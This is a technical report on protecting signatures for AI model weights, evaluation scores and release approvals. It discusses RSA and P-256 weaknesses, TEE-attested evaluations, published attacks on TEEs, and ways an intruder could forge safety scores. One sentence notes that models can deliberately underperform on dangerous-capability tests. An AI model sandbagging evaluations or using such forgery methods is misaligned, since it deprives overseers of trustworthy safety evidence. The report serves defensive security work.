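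Longer keys are much harder to attack. The researchers estimate the work at 2⁶⁵ operations for a 1,024-bit key, 2⁹⁰ for 2,048 bits and 2¹¹⁹ for 4,096 bits. A forger attacking a 2,048-bit key would therefore need about 34 million times as much computation as the team used. According to OpenNET, the forger would also need 2⁴³ requests, which would take 28 years at 10,000 a second. All three estimates are below the 2¹²⁸ operations that US and European guidance recommends as a minimum.

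### Where padding helps

Schneier (2026) notes in *New Attack Against RSA* that the forgery works only on unpadded RSA and that the underlying idea dates from 2007. Ordinary RSA signatures are padded, which means the signing software adds extra data to a hash before the RSA calculation. The main exception is blind signatures, which let a service sign something without seeing it.

Later work by Google DeepMind, UC San Diego and the French research institute Inria qualifies this reassurance for HSMs. According to Antipov, the common padding format PKCS#1 v1.5 may not make the attack harder when the attacker reaches the key through PKCS#11 and controls more than half of the block the device signs. The researchers checked only part of the mathematics for 64-byte hashes and did not produce a complete forgery. For 32-byte hashes, such as SHA-256, they estimate their method is about 1,600 times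 faster than the earlier one, but they have not run it on keys of a realistic size.

The attack does not apply to a device that hashes the message itself. A developer who signs models with RSA could therefore send the HSM her whole statement about the model instead of the statement's hash, if her software allows this. This adds little work because the statement is tiny compared with the weights. She can also check that the HSM refuses unpadded operations with her signing key.

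The same researchers used two of DeepMind's AI agents to repeat the original forgery calculation. The agents finished in less than four days and reduced the computation from 1,380 to 391 core-years, mostly through better code rather than new mathematics. The test used a program in place of the HSM and a problem whose answer the researchers already knew. Heninger's team had written its code by hand and predicted that AI and graphics processors would "almost certainly" reduce the computation needed. DeepMind's result followed about six weeks later.

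2,048-bit RSA keys are still impractical to attack. Kovacs (2026) describes them as still secure in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key costs about $30 million and that factoring a 2,048-bit key is some 100 billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

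NIST has long barred new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows people to verify old ones. This exception is risky unless each signature has a trustworthy date, because a verifier that accepts old signatures would otherwise also accept a new forgery.

### The NSA's warning

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's press release, which says that leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The release does not say which systems are affected or how badly.

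An accompanying technical advisory recommends that operators list the algorithms they use for signatures, certificates and key exchange, and look particularly for several that the NSA has not approved, including EdDSA (the family that contains Ed25519) and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. It recommends P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for root certificates that operators are updating, and accepts 2,048-bit RSA where older systems need it.

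The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but also saw no immediate threat. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publicly supported a faster move.

Everything more specific is inference or hearsay. The closest reading of the advisory is *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* by Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go language's cryptographic libraries. He noticed that the advisory's wording casts doubt on P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, without naming it, and concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA did not mention any advance in building quantum computers.

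Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the new advisory to include both whether or not anyone had found an attack. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's own standard also set a deadline of 1 January, which might explain some of the hurry.

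Hurst is right that the wording alone is inconclusive, but reports over the next three days favoured Valsorda's reading. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, first inferred a weakness in elliptic curves from the advisory and later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He did not know the details, and he warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack a real system.

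Petersson reports that Mozilla's cryptographers have not been told what the discovery is but understand it to be a substantial advance using ordinary computers. They describe a possible "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. He also reports that Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. This is much broader than Valsorda's conclusion. Prince may also have been thinking of quantum computers, since a large enough one would break both.

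By 5 December, nobody had published the discovery. The evidence is good enough to justify avoiding P-256 for a new long-lived signing key, because the alternatives have few drawbacks, but not to justify treating existing P-256 signatures as forgeries. If the threat is real but narrow, only wealthy attackers could exploit it, and they would choose keys worth a lot of money or influence, possibly including a leading AI developer's release key.

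### Which model signatures are exposed

OMS does not tie a signature to one algorithm. In 2025, Sigstore's standard software generated P-256 keys for keyless signing, and the model-signing library's instructions for creating a bare key used the same curve. Petersson says P-256 is also common in YubiKeys and TPMs. The owner of a large HSM usually chooses the algorithm when generating a key. A certificate or public key file identifies the algorithm, so developers and users can look it up.

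| Algorithm | Public evidence in December 2026 | Sensible use for model signatures |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 1,024 bits | Researchers have forged signatures using unpadded operations | None |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | No practical attack | Only where older systems require it |
| P-256 and Ed25519 | Outside experts suspect a serious weakness, but nobody has published one | Avoid for new long-lived keys |
| RSA, 3,072 bits, and P-384 | The NSA recommends them for updated roots | Temporary |
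| ML-DSA | A post-quantum standard with no known practical attack | The replacement, where signers and verifiers support it |

The table gives somewhat conflicting advice on RSA. According to Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026), Heninger's team argues in its paper that its result is a reason to abandon RSA entirely during the move to post-quantum algorithms. Ten weeks later, the NSA kept RSA as a fallback in its advisory. The two positions are compatible if the developer uses RSA only as a stopgap, with long keys and padding.

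A weakness in P-256 would affect long-lived and short-lived keys differently. Suppose an attacker needs a month of computing to work out one private key. He would have time to work out a developer's long-lived P-256 key, even if it were kept in the best HSM, and could then sign with it until verifiers reject it. With Sigstore, he could work out a short-lived key from its public certificate, but the certificate would have expired weeks earlier. Verifiers should reject his signature unless he can also forge a log receipt or timestamp from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

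A throwaway key in ordinary memory may therefore be safer against a slow attack of this kind than a permanent key in certified hardware. The attacker would do better to attack the long-lived keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and logs, so the algorithms Sigstore uses for those keys matter more than the one it uses for each developer's key.

### Changing the algorithm

NIST (2025) uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and firmware without interrupting a service. For signatures, the main replacement is ML-DSA. Its companion, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key but cannot sign.

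Software can adopt a new signature algorithm quickly. OpenSSL, one of the two cryptography libraries SoftHSM can use, added ML-DSA in April 2025, and SoftHSM 2.7.0 supports the PKCS#11 version needed to use it. A developer can install both in an afternoon, unless she relies on Debian's older package.

Certification takes longer. Federal agencies and many regulated companies have to use validated cryptographic modules. Hurst notes that OpenSSL's module, one of several that cover ML-DSA, did not receive its certificate until November 2026, about 19 months after the software's release. Suppliers then have to build the module into their own products. If a supplier has compiled an old copy of OpenSSL into its program, updating the host's copy does not update the one in the program.

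HSMs are further behind. Hurst found 23 post-quantum records among 854, and only six were for HSMs. Fourteen of the 23 covered the post-quantum signature algorithm ML-DSA, including all six for HSMs, and the other eight were for software. Other HSMs may support ML-DSA without a certificate that lists it.

Some small devices, such as YubiKeys, can't add new algorithms. Petersson says that Yubico's planned post-quantum key uses a new chip, so a developer who signs with a YubiKey will have to buy the new model, generate a new key on it and persuade verifiers to trust that key.

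SoftHSM's earlier support for ML-DSA is a poor reason to move a release key out of an HSM. An attacker with root access can copy any key in SoftHSM, including an ML-DSA key, whereas breaking P-384 would require a mathematical advance that nobody has reported. A developer whose HSM lacks ML-DSA can generate a P-384 key in it for now.

The developer could also sign each model twice, with a P-384 key in the HSM and an ML-DSA key in a software token, and have verifiers require both signatures. OMS keeps signatures in separate files, so she can publish both. An attacker who broke P-384 would still need the ML-DSA key, and one who copied that key from the host would still need the HSM. An attacker with root access could misuse both keys until the developer removed him, but he could not keep signing afterward.

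Two signatures also guard against a flaw in the newer algorithm. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because cryptographers have studied post-quantum algorithms for less time, so AI might find more weaknesses in them. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) cites AI-assisted improvements to attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature algorithm, though the improved attacks did not compromise any system in use.

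Valsorda is more confident about ML-DSA. Just before the NSA's warning, an AI company published a result about lattices, the mathematical structures ML-DSA is based on. He calls the result completely theoretical, and takes some comfort that AI companies have been looking for weaknesses and this was the best they found.

### Signatures that must last for years

A company may want to verify a model long after its release, for example when it reinstalls an old system or investigates an accident. According to Regenscheid (2026), NIST has proposed discouraging the use of RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. A model signed today could easily still be in use when those limits take effect. NIST drafted the dates in 2024, before the discoveries that prompted the NSA's warning.

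Breaking a signature algorithm does not undo checks made before the break, but it makes later checks unreliable, because a forger can then produce a signature that appears just as old as the genuine one. Encrypted messages are at risk as soon as an attacker records them, because he can decrypt them if he breaks the algorithm later.

A trusted timestamp can preserve an old signature's value by showing that it existed before its algorithm was broken. The timestamp authority's own algorithm must still be secure, so a P-256 timestamp on a P-256 signature adds little if P-256 is broken. A developer with an archive of signed models can get new timestamps that use a stronger algorithm, as long as she does so before anyone can forge the old signatures.

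She can also re-sign the old manifests with ML-DSA, after checking the files against her own records. This doesn't require changing the weights. The largest ML-DSA signatures are about 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for P-256. The difference can matter for a website that sends signatures with every connection, but not for a 131-gigabyte model.

New signatures protect users only once their software no longer trusts any vulnerable key, a point Valsorda makes about authentication in general. If a tool accepts either an ML-DSA or a P-256 signature, an attacker who can break P-256 can forge a P-256 signature and omit the ML-DSA one. The developer can replace her key in a day, but she may wait years for every customer to remove the old one.

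A simpler safeguard for customers who can't update their tools soon is to keep a tamper-proof record of the hashes of models they have already verified. None of the algorithms the NSA singled out is a hash function, so a saved hash should still identify the right files even if the signature on them can no longer be trusted.

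## Do weights, evaluation results and release approvals need different protection?

A well-guarded key and a sound algorithm make a signature hard to forge, but an attacker with root access to the host can write a false statement and have the developer's own key sign it. Whether anyone can detect this depends on the kind of statement. Anyone with a copy of the correct weights can hash them and compare the result with the signed hash. A test score is new information that the host itself produced, so there is nothing to compare it with. A release approval records a decision, and only the people responsible for that decision know whether they approved the release.

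### Weights and the independent copy

The host computes the hashes for a model's manifest (the list that OMS signs), so an attacker can swap the files before that step. The signature will then match the altered files.

A second machine can expose this by hashing its own copy of the model and comparing the results with the manifest. This check doesn't depend on the signing host or on where the key is stored. CoSAI suggests also computing one "root hash" for the whole model, which people can compare much more easily than a list of hundreds of hashes.

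The copy has to be independent, because a second machine that fetches the model from the release host will hash the attacker's files. CoSAI advises developers to sign as close as possible to the model's creation, and at the latest when they store it in a model hub. It also wants users to verify a model after downloading it and again just before loading it. Neither check detects a swap made before signing.

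Converted models are harder to check. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller hardware. This changes the weight files and their hashes, so someone who holds only the original has to repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings to check the converted version. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which 88.7 per cent of attempts to plant malicious changes in quantised models succeeded, although the models passed standard security checks.

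Nobody can check the training itself this way, because a second run would cost as much as the first and small differences between machines usually lead to different weights. The independent copy therefore has to come from the training platform, and it doesn't help if the attacker controlled that platform.

### A false score with a valid signature

Suppose a company accepts only models that score at least 90 per cent on a safety test, and a new model scores 71. An attacker with root access to the evaluation host changes the score in the results file to 93. The host sends the file's hash to the HSM, which signs it. The signed result is false, even though the key never left the hardware and the HSM's log has one entry for one evaluation.

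Someone else could rerun the test, but they would need the model, the questions and enough computing power. The developer may not want to hand over the weights, and the tester may not want to reveal the questions in case developers train on them.

A rerun also gives only an approximate score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same compressed model scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent on 500 questions from a general knowledge test, and attributes such small differences to the random choices a model makes as it generates text. A rerun would expose a score raised from 71 to 93, but an attacker who needs only two or three extra points could explain them as random variation.

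### Running the evaluation in a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the host's operating system and can prove which program is running. The confidential virtual machines to which Microsoft moved its signing services are one kind. An evaluation in a TEE works roughly as follows:

1. The processor loads the evaluation program into protected memory and records the program's hash.
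2. The program reads the model and the test questions, and hashes both.
3. The program runs the test and computes the score.
4. The TEE produces a signed attestation that ties the score to all three hashes. The signature traces back to the manufacturer's root certificate, as in the key attestation that HSMs offer.

If the TEE works as intended, an attacker with root access to the host can stop the test but can't change the score. He can supply a different model or an easier set of questions, but the attestation will then contain the wrong hash. A verifier therefore has to know the right hashes beforehand and check that the model's hash matches the weights she plans to use.

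*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built with Intel's SGX, which protects part of a single program. A short Python script measures a property of a model, such as its accuracy, and the TEE attests to the result. Hashing and attestation added at most 0.35 per cent to the running time of an accuracy test. This figure leaves out the time added by the TEE itself, because the researchers compared the test with the same job already running in one. Their largest model had 14.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while even a small language model today has billions.

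Duddu and colleagues also tried attesting to each answer a model gives. Each attestation took about 30 milliseconds, nearly 40 times as long as their smallest model took to produce an answer. To avoid this delay, they had the TEE generate an ordinary signing key, attest to it once, and sign every later answer with it. This cut the extra time for that model to less than a millisecond. The key is then a software key in memory, and only the TEE protects it from the host.

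### How *Attestable Audits* works

*Attestable Audits*, from the University of Cambridge, extends the idea to language models and to audits where the developer and auditor don't trust each other. The TEE starts from a published program, generates a fresh key pair and attests to the public key. After both parties check this attestation, the developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the TEE can read them.

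The audit runs in a sandbox inside the TEE, so malicious code in the test or the model can't tamper with the measurements. The sandbox releases a single overall result, and the TEE publishes an attestation of it in a transparency log. Users can then query the model in another TEE, which first checks that it has loaded the model the auditor tested.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a graphics processor (GPU). The researchers compared it with an ordinary processor and with a GPU.

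| | TEE | Ordinary processor, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the paper's prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without a TEE. The TEE would have needed 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, which the GPU could process in just over eight minutes.

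Memory limits forced the researchers to quantise the model, and the quantised version's accuracy was 7.5 points lower than that of the full model on the GPU, partly because it also had less room for text. Their system can prove that one model is a quantised copy of the other, but not that the two behave alike. A safety result for the quantised copy is therefore weak evidence about the full model.

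Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on an eight-GPU machine with and without the TEE features of its Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs. With these features on, generating text took about 1 to 3 per cent longer in a good configuration and 30 to 40 per cent longer in a poor one. On four GPUs, these features slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5 per cent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion.

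Two months before that study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposed using TEEs to prove that a particular safety evaluation gave a particular result, but named the lack of support for several GPUs at once as their central limitation. That limitation no longer applies to a model that fits on one machine. Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test security, and they left out the time needed for attestation and start-up.

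The same approach could help with weights, because a TEE can attest that a given program produced them from given data. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13 per cent longer with the protection on. The study did not cover the largest training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of GPUs across many machines.

### What an attested score leaves open

Running an evaluation in a TEE does not make the evaluation sound. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, stresses that attestation proves which code was loaded, not that the code is correct. If the evaluation program has a scoring error, it will produce wrong results that are still properly attested. The same is true of the misleadingly low score a model gets by deliberately performing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

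An attacker with root access can also exploit the variation between runs by repeating the test several times, publishing the best score and suppressing the others. A TEE can't prevent this because it can't force the host to pass on a result. A company that relies on the score can require a set number of runs, or fix the random choices in advance so that every run gives the same score.

The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the secret data or requiring trust in a chip maker. Such proofs have been far too slow for large models. Duddu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a very simple model took 72 seconds for one pass through about 260,000 records.

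### Attacks on TEEs

Researchers published several attacks on TEEs in 2025. Three of them need physical access to a server:

- Battering RAM defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV with a device that cost less than €50. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with the University of Birmingham, an attacker needs access to the server's motherboard, and the manufacturers can't easily fix the weakness because it lies in the hardware.
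- WireTap, like Battering RAM, works only on servers with an older type of memory, as a report quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains.
- TEE.fail works on servers with the newer type. The attacker also has to control the operating system.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes attacks that used less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose official status was up to date, and could use it to forge attestations for programs that ran without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation without running the work in a TEE. On a recent AMD server, they extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL while it ran in a confidential virtual machine. A software token in a TEE is therefore no substitute for an HSM when an attacker can physically reach the machine.

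The chip makers do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks. Asad and colleagues defend this position because the design assumes that whoever houses the server will protect it. Schneier disagrees, arguing that such technology is supposed to guard against physical access. For evaluations, which view is right depends on who might falsify the results. An outside intruder is unlikely to get into a cloud provider's data centre, but a developer who evaluates her own model on her own servers already has physical access to them, so her customers have good reason to agree with Schneier.

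Physical access is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the attacker does not have to physically reach the developer's machine. Somebody who buys a suitable server and extracts its attestation key can use that key to attest to false results elsewhere. An intruder with root access to an evaluation host could then replace the genuine attestation with a forged one. Chuang and colleagues report that, as a defence, some TEE users are starting to accept attestations only from listed processors in places known to be secure. A company that relies on attested scores should do the same rather than accept attestations from any genuine chip.

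Other attacks need only software. *RMPocalypse* (2025) affected every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP and let a malicious hypervisor (the program that runs a server's virtual machines) forge attestations and read protected memory. The attacker needs administrator rights, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0033* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that ETH Zürich said attackers with remote access could exploit the flaw.

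Two more followed in 2026. *Fabricked* describes forged AMD attestations that none of SEV-SNP's own checks detect. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that this attack also needs only software and that a malicious cloud host could carry it out. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts the secret their attestations depend on. Attestations from Milan chips therefore deserve little trust, even when they list current firmware.

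An intruder with root access to a server that the developer owns may also control its hypervisor, and could then use these software attacks until the developer fixes the flaw they exploit. Root access inside a rented virtual machine does not give him control of the provider's hypervisor, so running evaluations on a provider's hardware is safer in this respect than running them in-house.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that a verifier can choose which attestation to trust. An attacker would then have to break each TEE that the verifier requires. But a single broken TEE could leak the weights or the questions.

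Despite these flaws, a TEE makes a false score much harder to produce, because the attacker has to defeat a processor's protections rather than just edit a file. The developer benefits only if her signing service refuses to sign scores without a valid attestation, or if she publishes the attestation so that others can check it. Otherwise, the attacker can ignore the TEE and send the HSM a score he made up.

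### Release approvals and offline keys

A TEE can't confirm a release approval, because there is no computation to repeat. But a developer may hash and test thousands of checkpoints a year and release only a dozen models, so she can protect the approval key with a procedure that would be too slow for the keys that sign weights and evaluation results.

She can keep that key in a small HSM or USB token that is locked in a safe and never connected to a networked computer. For each release, the people responsible meet for a short ceremony:

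1. The training team and the evaluators each bring the model's root hash, which they computed on their own machines.
2. They compare the two hashes and enter the approval on a computer that has never been online. It names the model, the hash, the permitted use and an expiry date.
3. Enough of them unlock the device to meet the rule for quorum approval, and it signs.
4. They carry the signature out on a removable disk and check it against the public key on another machine.
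5. They record how many signatures the device made and lock it away again.

An attacker with root access to the release host can never reach the key. To get a false approval, he would have to mislead both teams before the meeting or tamper with the offline computer. Each team brings its own hash, whereas Bybit's signers all relied on one compromised web page.

A ceremony can still go wrong, as eMudhra's did, and it is slow. The developer needs enough deputies to hold one at short notice in case she has to replace a faulty model.

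An offline key doesn't stop an attacker from reusing a genuine approval. If the developer approves a model in March and withdraws it in June because of a safety problem, the March signature is still valid, and an attacker who controls a deployment system could present it in July. The approval's expiry date limits how long this works, and users' software can also refuse any version older than the latest one it has seen.

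The approval key must also be separate from the key that signs weights, and verifiers must accept only the approval key's signature as permission to deploy. If a company's software accepts any signature from the developer, an attacker can misuse the automated key on the release host and won't need the approval key in the safe.

### Published advice on storing these keys

The two most relevant frameworks say a lot about what to sign and little about where to keep the keys. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity:

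| Level | What the developer signs |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files, tied to their creator |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links between the model and whatever it was built from |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Detailed records of the model's development, properties and compliance, which software can check against a company's rules |

Signed weights belong at CoSAI's Level 1, while evaluation results fit only at Level 3. A release approval could also go at Level 3, although CoSAI doesn't describe one. The levels rank how much information the signatures cover, not how hard they are to obtain fraudulently. A developer could reach Level 3 with every key in SoftHSM, and an intruder could then forge a far more detailed and persuasive set of records than at Level 1.

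On key storage, CoSAI warns only that traditional keys may leak and let attackers sign malicious files, and it points to short-lived certificates such as Sigstore's. Its example of a leak is SolarWinds, which is odd because the attackers there tampered with the software before it was signed, and short-lived certificates do not prevent that.

CoSAI also expects companies at different levels to work together, so a Level 3 system may have to accept a partner's model that has only a basic signature. If that system treats missing evaluations as normal, an attacker can hide a bad result by deleting it. Companies should therefore list which partners may omit which records.

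Sharif proposes a more ambitious scheme in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A chain of signed records would run from the training data through the weights and any quantised version to the deployed model and each of its answers. Each record would include the hash of the one before it. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one has a single author, who works at the company CyberSecAI, and expires on 2 October 2026.

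The draft has three tiers of keys:

| Key | Lifetime | Storage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Root key, which signs the model keys | Years | An HSM at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or above |
| Model signing keys, one for each family of models | Months | None |
| Keys that sign a deployed model's answers | Days to weeks | None |

The draft's section on risks mentions HSMs, TPMs and TEEs as general protection against side channels, and recommends multi-person ceremonies for the root key. But the model signing key could be in a software token, where an attacker could copy it and sign altered weights for a whole family of models for months. The draft's revocation instructions mention only the short-lived keys that sign answers.

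Sharif's draft has no record for evaluation results or release approvals. Its training data record includes the number of suspicious documents found by screening, which is zero in the draft's example. An attacker with root access to the training host could enter a false zero, and the record would still carry a valid signature. The draft also specifies P-256 for every signature, which was a normal choice in March 2026 but looks like a poor one after the NSA's December warning.

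Advice on protecting weights mostly concerns secrecy, so it does not fill the gap. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Schnabl and colleagues cite, is about preventing theft of the weights. A developer who publishes her weights doesn't need to keep them secret, but she still needs a safe signing key. The 2018 code-signing paper from NIST and the NSA is more useful for this than either framework because it separates the machines that prepare files from the one that signs them.

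### What root access achieves in each case

The table below assumes that the attacker has root access to the host that prepares the statement and requests the signature, that the HSM has no exploitable flaw, and that the approvers use separate machines.

| Claim | Software token | HSM | HSM with independent approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | He copies the key and can sign altered files until verifiers reject it | He gets signatures on altered files until the owner cuts off the host | He can delay a release, but altered files fail if the approver compares their hashes with an independent copy |
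| Evaluation results | He copies the key and can sign false scores for present and future models | He gets signatures on false scores until the owner cuts off the host | He succeeds if the approver sees only the host's report, but fails if the approver checks a sound TEE attestation; a rerun exposes only large changes |
| Release approvals | He copies the key and can approve any version, including later ones | He can approve any version whose hash he has before the owner cuts off the host | He can delay a release or reuse an old approval, but can't get a new one if the approvers confirm the hash and their decision away from the host |
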